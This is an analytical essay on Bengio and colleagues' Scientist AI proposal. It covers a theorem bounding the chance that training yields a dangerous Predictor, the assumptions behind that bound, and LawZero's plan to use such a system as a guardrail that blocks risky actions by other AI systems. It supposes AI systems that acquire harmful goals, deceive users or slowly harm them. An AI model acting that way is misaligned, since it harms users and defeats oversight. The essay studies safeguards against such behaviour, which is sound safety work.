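Ignorance and disinterest protect people in different ways. A science-only AI that somehow acquired a harmful goal would at first be bad at deceiving anyone. Scientist AI would already know how its users think, so its safety depends much more on the claim that training won't produce such a goal.

Bengio and colleagues support that claim with a theorem. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event above a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They then group all possible Predictors into bands according to how far each is from the ideal answers, and prove that

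$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

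The proof takes a few lines of algebra, assuming $C$ exists. The safety argument depends on both numbers being small, but nobody can compute either directly. The reason to expect a small $R$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a chatbot slowly harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to miss 100 critical messages for each. If each mistake had a 1 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

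The paper gives this only as a sense of scale. Its theorem rightly doesn't assume that mistakes are independent, because they often share a cause. For example, a Predictor that wrongly assumed chatbots can't hurt people would miss all 10,000 messages. Some such errors would come from missing data, which the result doesn't cover. Measuring $R$ among highly accurate Predictors by sampling random networks is also impractical, because a random network is almost never accurate.

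The case for a small $C$ is that nothing in training points towards harm, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but such accidents are what researchers worry about when they discuss unintended goals. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for dangerous Predictors among trained ones with similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim, but a search that found none wouldn't prove it.

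Several other conditions have to hold:

- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer the Predictor's answers towards harm.
- The ideal answers, given the available data, recognise the relevant dangers well enough for the guardrail to work over a long series of releases. The result measures harm by those answers, not by what would really happen.
- People have specified the harmful event adequately.
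- Withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which it may not be for a doctor in an emergency.

The result doesn't cover people who misuse honest answers, ordinary mistakes, or several Predictors working together.

Much of the system doesn't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for software that separates facts from claims, but give no algorithm for it. Sorting the whole internet this way would be a large undertaking, and mistakes would put false claims among the facts. They also want to train the Predictor from scratch, because a pretrained language model has already learned to imitate people. Experiments that start from a language model could provide evidence about the approach, but wouldn't meet the design's conditions. Another open problem is getting accurate answers to questions about the effects of the Predictor's own outputs.

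None of the three paper summaries on LawZero's research page reports a trained Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These products will first check the actions of other AI systems, including Claude and Gemini, and block actions that seem too risky. A laboratory that used Scientist AI this way would still have an assistant that models people, and the system monitoring it would model people too.
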